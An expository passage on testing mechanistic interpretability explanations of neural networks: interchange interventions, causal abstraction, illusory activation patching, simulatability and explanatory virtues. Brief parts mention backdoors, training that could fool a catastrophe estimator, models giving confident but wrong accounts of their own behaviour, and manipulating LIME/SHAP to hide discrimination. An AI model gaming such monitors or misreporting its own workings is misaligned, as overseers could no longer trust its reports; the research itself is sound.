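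The same approach works less well for a unit that one explanation calls an OR gate and another an AND gate. The unit in the illustration produces 0, 1 or 2, and each label leaves out one of the differences between these values. Which label is better depends on whether later units respond to the difference between 0 and 1 or to the difference between 1 and 2. This is a fact about the network that a researcher can investigate by changing the unit's value and watching the output.

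Some explanations may also be impossible to tell apart by experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. If two explanations of a network led to the same answer to every question about its inputs and parts, a researcher could also use the more convenient one without making any wrong predictions.

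## Testing an explanation by changing the network

A researcher who sees only a network's outputs can't tell whether a rule that predicts them describes the network's internal steps. She can find out more by changing something inside the network and checking whether the rule predicts the result. This test applies Woodward's condition to the network's parts.

Reading a network's activations doesn't show whether the network uses the information in them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. To learn whether a network uses what a probe finds, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, researchers have to change the activations and check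 whether the network produces a different verb form.

### Causal questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, in its definition of identifiability, measures an explanation by its average error over a set of causal questions. Here $\mu$ is the choice of questions and their weights, and $L_\mu$ is the average error. Some questions are about the network as it is, and others are about the network after someone has altered it.

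Ordinary output-matching is the special case in which $\mu$ contains only questions about the unaltered network. The simple rule for clock arithmetic has no error on those questions, but it fails once $\mu$ includes a question about the effect of removing one of the network's waves.

A researcher could make a favourite explanation look good by leaving out questions it answers badly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows any choice of questions but asks researchers to report which they chose and how much error remains with the best explanation they found. If even the best straight-line formula leaves a large error, the researcher needs to consider other kinds of explanation.

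### Matching steps to parts

We can use an explanation to answer questions about a network's insides only if it connects its steps to parts of the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) defined this connection precisely, using the idea of causal abstraction, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

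In the version they use, constructive abstraction, researchers assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none. The algorithm can be much simpler than the network. For example, it may have only a few connections even when every unit in one layer of the network feeds every unit in the next.

The explanation must include the assignment of the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding changes even if their agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is.

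### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that takes three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$. Another is that it first computes $y+z$ and then adds $x$. Both predict the right output for all 1,000 possible inputs, such as 6 for the input (1, 2, 3).

Suppose that the two hypotheses disagree about one group of hidden units, which holds either $x+y$ or $y+z$, while the remaining digit reaches the output by another route. An interchange intervention can decide between them:

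1. Run the network on (4, 5, 7) and record the activations of the hidden group.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the two predictions.

If the group holds $x+y$, it now contains 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the 3 from the second input to get 12. If it holds $y+z$, it contains 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the 1 to get 13. Any other output counts against both hypotheses. If the group held only $x$, for example, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

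Some pairs of inputs can't distinguish these two hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues take the hidden value from (4, 5, 6), which is enough to illustrate the method, but both hypotheses then predict 12. The predictions agree whenever the first and third digits change by the same amount from one input to the other, which happens in about one in 15 randomly chosen pairs.

A hypothesis's interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it predicts the right output. This equals $1 - L_\mu$ when every swap is equally likely and the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the network forms $x+y$, the hypothesis that it does scores 100 per cent and its rival scores about 7 per cent, although both match every output of the unaltered network.

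A computer could try all million pairs of inputs for this network. For a language model, researchers can try only a sample, so the accuracy is an estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* criticizes researchers for typically reporting this estimate without a margin of error.

Geiger and colleagues also tested two trained networks that judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence with "chair" in place of "book". The correct answers came from an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, and they looked for its steps inside the networks. A network based on BERT was right 88 per cent of the time, and swaps showed that it partly followed the algorithm's structure. The researchers found no such structure in a simpler network, which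 was right 46 per cent of the time. The BERT result is more informative, because a network that gets most answers wrong could hardly be following the algorithm that produced the correct ones.

In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, proposed a related test called causal scrubbing. They replaced activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the hypothesis was right, and checked whether the network still performed as well. In the addition example, suppose the hypothesis is that the hidden group holds $x+y$. If it is right, replacing the group's activations on (1, 2, 3) with those from (2, 1, 9) should leave the output at 6, because 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 are both 3. If the group actually holds $y+z$, the output will be 1 + 10 = 11. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covered causal scrubbing and interchange interventions in a single theory.

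### Variables spread over several units

Real networks often spread a variable over several units, so there may be no group that holds $x+y$ alone. Write $s$ for $x+y$, and suppose that two units hold

$$h_1 = s + 2z, \qquad h_2 = 2s - z$$

and that the network outputs $(3h_1 + h_2)/5$, which equals $s+z$. On (1, 2, 3), $s$ and $z$ are both 3, so the units hold 9 and 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 7) they hold 23 and 11. Swapping only the first unit's activation gives 14.4, and swapping only the second gives 7.6. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network never forms $x+y$.

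She can recover the variables by converting the activations:

$$s = \frac{h_1 + 2h_2}{5}, \qquad z = \frac{2h_1 - h_2}{5}$$

She then replaces $s$ with 9, leaves $z$ at 3, and converts back. Both units now hold 15, and the output is 12, as the $x+y$ hypothesis predicts.

The conversion was easy to find in this example because the formulas were given, but researchers usually have to search for it in a trained network. The standard method is distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). A program starts with some conversion and adjusts it to maximize how often swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. The original method allows only conversions that rotate the axes, like turning a map so that a road runs straight up the page.

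A high score therefore needs careful interpretation, because the program adjusted the conversion to make the hypothesis succeed. The more freedom the program has to adjust the conversion, the less we can learn about the network from a high score.

### Conversions that can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the conversion, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

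- It is possible to number the network's inputs one by one, as it is with all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

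The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs. Roughly, it holds because each input produces different activations. A complicated enough conversion can therefore handle each combination of swapped and unswapped values separately, and turn it back into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. For an addition network that meets the conditions, one such conversion would make the $x+y$ hypothesis pass every swap, and another would do the same for $y+z$.

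The two-unit example violates the second condition. Its units hold the same numbers for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so no conversion could recover $y+z$, which is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. Sutter and colleagues argue that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, almost certainly satisfy this condition when their weights are random, ignoring the rounding of numbers.

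The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. In one, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on inputs made of four groups of numbers. The correct output depended on whether two comparisons, the first group with the second and the third with the fourth, gave the same result (equal or unequal). The trained network was almost perfectly accurate. An algorithm that makes the two comparisons separately fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones when the conversions were linear, but it fitted nearly perfectly in every layer when they were non-linear. The apparent difference between the layers therefore depended on the kind of conversion. The most complex conversion scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

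They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. Complex conversions scored 100 per cent on random models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Those models can't complete the sentences correctly, so the successful swaps can't have shown how they do it.

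The same experiments show that the problem has limits, however. A program may fail to find a conversion even when one exists. One algorithm for the comparison task begins by copying the first group of numbers, and it scored about 50 per cent with every kind of conversion. Sutter and colleagues think their conversions were too small for it. Conversions trained on some names also worked on new examples with those names but had low accuracy on other names, so testing on new names exposes at least some of the false matches.

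Another response is to allow only linear conversions. On the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the scores of linear conversions rose roughly as the largest model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the information linearly, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. The lack of examples in large models gives the restriction limited support, because most researchers have looked with linear methods.

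If a researcher fixes the conversion before seeing the results of the swaps, as in the two-unit example, the theorem doesn't undermine her test. She can't adjust the conversion to fit the results, so a wrong hypothesis will probably fail.

### Pathways the network does not normally use

Replacing activations (also called activation patching) can mislead researchers even when the conversion is simple. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a replacement can change the output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway".

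Suppose that an internal value $u$ is 1 when the input has some property and −1 when it doesn't, but that nothing later in the network uses $u$. A second value, $v$, would change the output if it rose, but it is zero on all ordinary inputs. A researcher treats the diagonal between $u$ and $v$ as a single variable and swaps the position along it. Before the swap, $(u, v)$ is (−1, 0) on one input and (1, 0) on the other. Moving the first input along the diagonal until it is level with the second adds 1 to both values:

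$$(-1,\, 0) + (1,\, 1) = (0,\, 1)$$

Now $v$ is 1, and the output changes as if the network had been using the property. The researcher correctly predicted the effect of her change, but the change affected the output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues ask what further evidence would show that a successful swap reflects the network's normal workings, rather than concluding that patching is useless. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and others, who point out that a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. If so, a finding isn't false just because it involves a value like $u$. The more telling fact in the example is that $v$ stays at zero unless somebody interferes.

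Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a related illusion that needs no dormant pathway. They invented a false rule of English, that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", and searched for it in a Pythia model with a billion weights. They found a conversion under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb as the false rule predicts. The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and the conversion adds a connection between them that the model lacks. Similarly, if someone touched a battery to a doorbell whenever a visitor pressed its broken button, the bell would ring as if the button worked.

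The conversions were linear and only slightly more flexible than the original rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a linear conversion of this kind exists whenever the inputs form clear enough clusters along one direction and another direction controls the output strongly enough. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Limiting researchers to linear conversions therefore doesn't solve the problem.

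The same thing can happen with a hypothesis that is more believable than the rule about gender. In two-digit addition, a natural guess is that a language model keeps track of whether to carry a one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for this carry variable in the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, and adding 18 and 11 doesn't. Replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible conversion succeeded.

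They then removed the two dimensions that the conversion found. About 45 per cent of random two-digit additions need a carry, so a model that lost its only record of the carry should get many of them wrong. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Other parts of the model may have compensated, as they can in an overdetermined network, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on what the conversion found. The researchers could also connect the carry information to changes of amounts other than ten, which a genuine carry would not produce.

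They also compare the swapped states with those that occur naturally. For the real rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, unaltered sentences with singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the false rule and the carry, the unaltered inputs all lay between the regions that changed the output, so the swaps had pushed the model into states that these inputs do not normally produce.

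### Repairing a network

Engineers studied the Tacoma Narrows Bridge partly to find out what to build instead, and an account of a network's failure can likewise suggest a repair. Williams and colleagues count it as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations that they show how to change or control what they explain. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to try out such changes, partly because success is evidence that a finding is about the network and not a by-product of the method. They ask that a repair should:

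- do better than standard remedies, such as rewording the prompt or training the network further;
- work in different settings and with different random starting points;
- leave the network's other abilities intact.

One of their examples is a 2025 study by Agia and colleagues of robots that learn from demonstrations. The researchers used influence functions to identify demonstrations that made the robots perform worse. Influence functions estimate how a trained network would have differed if a particular training example had counted for more or less. Training on a selected 33 per cent of the original data gave state-of-the-art results.

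This repair supports the diagnosis that some of the demonstrations did harm only to the extent that the selected third works better than a third chosen at random. A random third is the right comparison because the robots might have needed less data anyway. But even a large difference would not show which steps inside the network went wrong, just as taping the girders could not show how the wind moved the deck.

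Researchers who claim to have found where something goes wrong inside a network might expect that to be the best place to fix it. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using facts that language models have learned. To find where a model stores a fact, researchers ask it about a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and add random noise to its representation of the subject so that it no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the answer, the fact seems to be stored there. Other researchers had already used this method to choose a layer to edit, and had successfully rewritten facts there.

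Hase and colleagues rewrote facts at different layers and compared the results. Knowing where a fact seemed to be stored barely helped them predict where rewriting it would work best. In one variant of the task the two were related, but they could predict success far better just from knowing which layer they had edited.

This means that a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there. The method may still find the right layer, because a fact has to pass through later layers on its way to the output, and an edit at any of them might override it.

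How much a successful repair supports a diagnosis depends on how likely the repair was to work if the diagnosis was wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her diagnosis is right. If it is right, her repair has a 90 per cent chance of working, but many changes would fix the fault, so it has an 80 per cent chance even if she is wrong. After it works, the probability that her diagnosis is right is

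$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

so she has learned very little. If the repair had only a 10 per cent chance of working under a wrong diagnosis, its success would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that repairs to neural networks often resemble the first case. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which rewording the prompt or further training often controlled language models better than methods based on the models' internals. They also describe a 2024 method by Casper and colleagues, who disturbed a network's internal activations during training to make it more robust. This removed backdoors, which are hidden faults that a particular input triggers, and was also meant to protect against unforeseen faults. A developer can use such a general remedy without diagnosing the particular fault.

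Researchers can also make success more likely by trying a change at several places and strengths and reporting the best result. Ameisen and colleagues often chose layers this way, so their interventions support the attribution graphs less strongly.

A successful repair is better evidence for a diagnosis when a rival diagnosis predicts that the repair will fail. Stiffening the deck at Tacoma would have been such a test, because it should have prevented flutter but raised the deck's natural frequency to match that of the vortices. A researcher can test her diagnosis of a network by making the same change in places where the diagnosis implies it shouldn't work, as Hase and colleagues did by editing other layers. If the change works equally well there, it may still be a useful repair, but its success is no reason to prefer her diagnosis.

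## Whether an explanation must also be understandable, true or useful

Suppose a researcher copies every weight of a neural network onto another computer. The copy gives the same output as the original on every input, and the two still agree after she makes the same intervention on both, such as switching off a matching unit in each. No explanation could answer causal questions about the network more accurately. Yet the copy doesn't explain anything. The woman who asked why her insurance estimate was higher than her brother's can't follow the original network, and she couldn't follow the copy either.

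Physicists also train networks to copy slow simulations, because the copies take much less computing time. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) accept a black box for this purpose if it reproduces the simulation's predictions accurately and people know where it stops being reliable. But a copy that meets these conditions still doesn't explain why the simulation gives a certain result.

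The exact copy is accurate, since each of its parts matches a part of the network. The most natural suggestion is that it fails as an explanation because nobody can understand it.

### Predicting well and understanding little

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that in some parts of neuroscience the models that predict best are the ones scientists understand least. Her test of understanding comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who adapted it from the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman. Under this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. Anyone who knows Torricelli's explanation of the barometer can tell that the mercury will sink on the way up a mountain before working out how far. But someone with an exact copy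 of a large neural network usually can't tell what it will do without running it.

One of Chirimuuta's cases is the decoder, a program that takes signals from the part of the brain that controls movement and works out how a person intends to move, so that a computer can move a robotic arm or a cursor. A method from 1986 gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds up these directions, weighting each by how fast the neuron fires:

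$$\mathbf{d} = \sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is a neuron's preferred direction, $r_i$ is its firing rate and $\mathbf{d}$ is the predicted movement. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 40 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times, the predicted movement is mostly down and slightly left, about 14 degrees from vertical. A reader can tell roughly where the arm will go without calculating the sum.

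This method assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly and that each neuron's firing rate follows a simple curve as the direction changes. Both assumptions are false, but the method worked surprisingly well. Some newer decoders use a neural network trained to match firing to movement, and they get users to their targets faster. But the people who build them can't predict how faster firing in a particular neuron would change the movement.

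Models of vision have developed in a similar way. In early models, a neuron adds up the light in some parts of the scene and subtracts the light in others. These models predict the neuron's responses to dots and bars fairly well, but not to photographs. Researchers later trained neural networks on recordings of how cells in the retina responded to 25 minutes of moving images. Even a network trained only on responses to white noise, which looks like television static, predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

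Chirimuuta argues that the networks are both more accurate and harder to understand because they reproduce more of the complicated ways in which neurons respond to the world. Even if somebody wrote out a network's calculation as an equation, she says, it would have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do. She expects this trade-off where simple formulas fit a system badly and scientists want predictions outside the laboratory, but she does not claim that it holds everywhere.

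An easily understood model can mislead people about the system it represents. The straight-line copy of the insurance network passes de Regt's test, because anyone can see that each extra year of age adds the same amount to the estimate. The network's own estimates, though, may rise slowly up to age 50 and steeply after that. Chirimuuta accepts that models can provide understanding without being literally true, and thinks that people often need simplification and distortion to understand anything as complicated as a brain. But people learned something about the brain from the early decoders only to the extent that its neurons combine in roughly the way the decoders represented. If the neurons combined differently, the decoders would have been just as easy to understand, but people would have learned something false from them.

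### Testing whether an explanation helps someone predict

De Regt's test relies on scientists' judgement of what they can foresee. Simulatability replaces this judgement with a score, which measures how well an observer can predict a network's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure for a language model in two phases:

1. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a new question about the same material, and predicts the model's answer to the new question.
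2. The observer does this again, but also sees an explanation of the model's first answer.

Suppose a language model reads a recipe, answers that a vegan can't eat the dish, and explains that the dish contains honey. Someone then asks the model whether a vegan could eat it if the cook replaced the honey with sugar. If the explanation is correct and the honey was the only problem, the model should now answer yes.

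The score is the improvement from one phase to the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a similar formula for a program that learns to imitate a model:

$$\text{Sim} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without them}$$

If an observer predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 85 with them, the score is the difference, 5 percentage points. Reporting only the 85 would credit the explanations with answers the observer could already predict.

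Controlled studies with people are hard to run on a large scale, so researchers often use a language model as the observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test with five such observers, from Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, to Claude Opus 4.8. The observers tried to predict the behaviour of two other language models, with 8 billion and 397 billion weights, from those models' explanations of their own mistakes and odd behaviour. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either model. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak observers but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

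Other tests have gone better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that leading language models' explanations of themselves help observers predict their behaviour in seven subject areas, compared with no explanation, and that models have some advantage over outsiders in explaining themselves. This result and the less favourable one may both be correct. A model's mistakes and oddities are probably harder for it to explain than its ordinary answers, and an observer who can't foresee them needs an explanation more. The type of task may also matter. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) mentions that explanations helped more on tasks that test a skill than on those that test knowledge.

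It also warns that a language model acting as the observer may answer without using the explanation. Such an observer could get nearly every answer right because it resembles the model it is predicting, and even an excellent explanation would then score close to zero. The score therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation, as the opposite effects on weak and strong observers show. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) partly addresses this by running the test with both people and language models.

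An explanation can get a perfect score and still be wrong about a network's steps. The rule for clock arithmetic that subtracts twelve is an example. An exact copy of the network would also get a perfect score if the observer were a computer that could run it.

### Shorter proofs and cheaper estimates

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression. In their view, a good explanation uses regularities to describe something more briefly. An exact copy of a network doesn't do this, because it is as long as the network. They add that not all compression helps understanding. Zipping a file, for example, doesn't make it easier to understand.

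In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues present a way to measure how much work an explanation saves. They studied small networks that output the largest number in a list, and tried to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all lists right.

Suppose each list has four numbers and each number is between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Someone with an exact copy of the network can prove its accuracy by running the copy on all of them, without understanding how it works. Suppose a researcher then discovers that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and outputs the number that gets the most. She can compare the attention given to the two numbers in each of the $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ possible pairs and use these comparisons to work out a minimum accuracy across all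 the lists.

The shorter proof usually guarantees less. If the network is right on 99 per cent of lists, the proof may guarantee only 90 per cent, because the researcher has to assume the worst about anything she left out. Gross and colleagues observed that they could use the gap between the guaranteed and real accuracy to grade an explanation. A researcher who has misunderstood the network has to assume the worst about more of it, so her guarantee is weaker.

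A correct explanation can also score poorly. The network's calculation contains many small errors without a pattern, and a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies from the positions it attends to, and the proofs did not lead them to any qualitatively new insight. Their networks had only one layer and no MLPs, which make up much of a language model.

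The Alignment Research Center, which wants to prevent AI systems from causing catastrophes, works on such estimates. In *Competing with sampling*, it describes its goal as learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. This goal rules out the exact copy as an explanation, because one can do little with the copy except run it on random inputs.

Random inputs are a poor way to learn about rare events. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives the example of a network $M$ and a second network $C$, which outputs 1 if $M$ does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The probability of a catastrophe is

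$$p = \mathbb{E}_x\big[C(M(x))\big]$$

Suppose $p$ is one in 100 million and a researcher tries a million inputs. She has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a catastrophe, so she will almost certainly estimate $p$ as zero. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center presents a method that calculates the estimate from the network's weights, without running the network on any inputs. Using about as much computing as sampling, the method sometimes came within 30 per cent of the right answer for events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect. In this example, its estimate would be between 0.7 and 1.3 in 100 million.

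These networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows the advantage over sampling in theory and in experiments, but only for networks of this kind. The Alignment Research Center hopes to go much further with its "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate something about a network, an algorithm that exploits the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. *Low probability estimation* suggests that this principle could become a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

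As a definition of explanation, however, it doesn't require that anyone understand the explanation. A program might exploit a network's structure very efficiently in a way nobody could follow, like the zipped file. An estimate can also mislead if developers use it in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* outlines a plan to train a network until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. The training could achieve this by making the network safer or by making the estimate wrong, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate when networks are trained against it.

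### Conditions for a true account of the mechanism

People can understand the subtraction rule for clock arithmetic, predict with it and state it in one line. But it lacks what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, their version of mechanistic faithfulness. They require a mechanistic explanation of a network to be:

- model-level, meaning that it is about the network itself and not about the larger system that uses the network;
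- ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network;
- causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect, and doesn't just cite a correlation or a general law;
- falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The subtraction rule is falsifiable, but the network never subtracts twelve, so the rule isn't ontic or causal-mechanistic. The exact copy seems to meet all four conditions.

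Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also need a way to choose between explanations that meet the conditions. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they mention two research teams that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same network on the same task. To judge such cases, they collect "explanatory virtues" from several philosophical traditions and argue that an explanation with more of them is more likely to be true.

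Some of the virtues concern how well an explanation $E$ fits the data. Accuracy is the probability of the data that people used to make the explanation, if the explanation is true. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that they collected later. Co-explanation measures whether an explanation connects separate observations:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times \dots \times P(x_n \mid E)}$$

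Suppose an explanation implies that the same unit controls a network's answers to two yes-or-no questions, so the answers always agree, but gives no information about whether the unit is on. Each answer then has a one-half probability of being yes. The probability that both are yes is also one half, whereas it would be one quarter if the answers were independent. The ratio of these two probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives one bit of co-explanation.

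Other virtues concern the explanation itself. An explanation may be simple because it mentions few things, because its description is short, or because a short program can generate it, and these three measures can rank explanations differently. An explanation should also be "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity $k$:

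$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. For example, if a researcher adds an exception that takes 10 bits to state and improves the fit by only 3 bits, the score falls by 7. An exact copy of the network fits the data perfectly but scores badly, because a billion weights of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to state. Most of the weights hardly affect any given behaviour, so leaving some of them out could improve the score.

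These virtues help explain what is wrong with the copy, but they don't always favour the correct mechanism. If the data are only the clock-arithmetic network's outputs, the subtraction rule beats the account with waves because it is much simpler. The result depends on what the researcher decides to count as data, just as it depends on which causal questions the researcher chooses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws, and connections between separate observations. They consider compact proofs promising because these take many of the explanatory virtues into account.

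### Rudin's objection and the reply from idealization

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that any explanation of a network other than the network itself must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the network perfectly, people could use it instead of the network. For high-stakes decisions, she wants people to replace black boxes with models they can follow from the start, such as short decision trees, which she says are often about as accurate.

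Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls one version of this worry the rationalization objection. He sets it out as an argument:

1. An explanation of this kind computes something different from what the network computes.
2. It doesn't match the network's outputs perfectly.
3. If both of these are true, it probably doesn't give people much understanding of the network.
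4. Therefore, it doesn't give people much understanding of the network.

Fleisher accepts the first two claims. His main example is LIME, a widely used method that explains a single decision by fitting a straight-line formula to the network's outputs for similar cases. The network doesn't use that formula, and the formula's predictions are sometimes wrong.

He denies the third claim because it would also rule out much of science. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that haven't. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve by treating it as a repeated game in which bats do better in the long run if they share with those that share. Their model assumes that bats always meet in pairs, that they reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. These assumptions are all false, but the model still shows how sharing can benefit the bats that do it. Fleisher argues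 that LIME's falsehoods can help in the same ways, by making the explanation simple, showing which features don't matter, and directing attention to one pattern among many.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a falsehood doesn't automatically ruin an explanation, but some falsehoods do. In 2021, to save computation, the Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. By contrast, physicists who ignore collisions between gas molecules can put them back into the equation and see that they hardly matter at low pressure. Fleisher has not done a similar check for LIME. Sullivan thinks Fleisher has shown what such methods are meant to do, but not that they succeed.

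She proposes some tests. Write $b(x)$ for the network's decision and $e(x)$ for the explanation's. The "map" rule requires the two to agree on every input:

$$b(x) = e(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The "elimination" rule concerns the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any or all of them from the input must leave the network's decision unchanged:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ among the irrelevant features}$$

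Here $X$ is the full set of features. Under a third rule, either requirement only has to hold with high enough probability.

Suppose an explanation implies that the woman's estimate is high because she smokes, and that her region and number of children don't matter. The elimination rule requires the estimate to stay high when someone removes her region, her number of children, or both. The rule includes removing both because each might make up for the loss of the other. In practice, "removing" a feature usually means replacing it with a neutral value, and the result may depend on which value is used.

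LIME and SHAP, another popular method, do poorly by these standards. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the network only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Another team made LIME and SHAP miss the feature that mattered most to a decision, a technique a lender could use to conceal discrimination. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination rule directly.

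She also raises a problem that better methods wouldn't solve. A physicist knows roughly when to distrust the gas law, but a loan applicant given a LIME explanation probably doesn't know that it is an idealization.

Rudin is right that a simpler explanation must differ from the network somewhere, but the difference may not matter for the question someone is asking. The woman needs an explanation that is correct about what separates her from her brother, and it can be wrong about people unlike either of them. Whoever offers the explanation must show that its mistakes are limited to such people. The exact copy passes both of Sullivan's main rules because it agrees with the network on every input and never treats a feature as irrelevant, so there is nothing to remove. The rules exclude explanations that leave out something important, but not ones that leave out too little.

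### Judging an explanation by its use

Which details an explanation should leave out depends on what someone wants to know. Van Fraassen holds that explanations answer questions set by a context. On this view, the exact copy fails as an explanation because it doesn't answer the woman's question. It contains the information she needs but doesn't pick it out. A developer who wants to know why the same network runs slowly needs different information from the same weights. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly holds that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or a decision understandable to the people it concerns. He adds that researchers can't aim at this until they know what it means to understand a model.

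Some researchers prefer to judge explanations by what people can do with them. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. They grade such work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested that action. A suggestion that a finding "could inform safety research" ranks lowest for precision. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The right action also depends on the audience. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, and a list of the pixels that affected it won't help her much.

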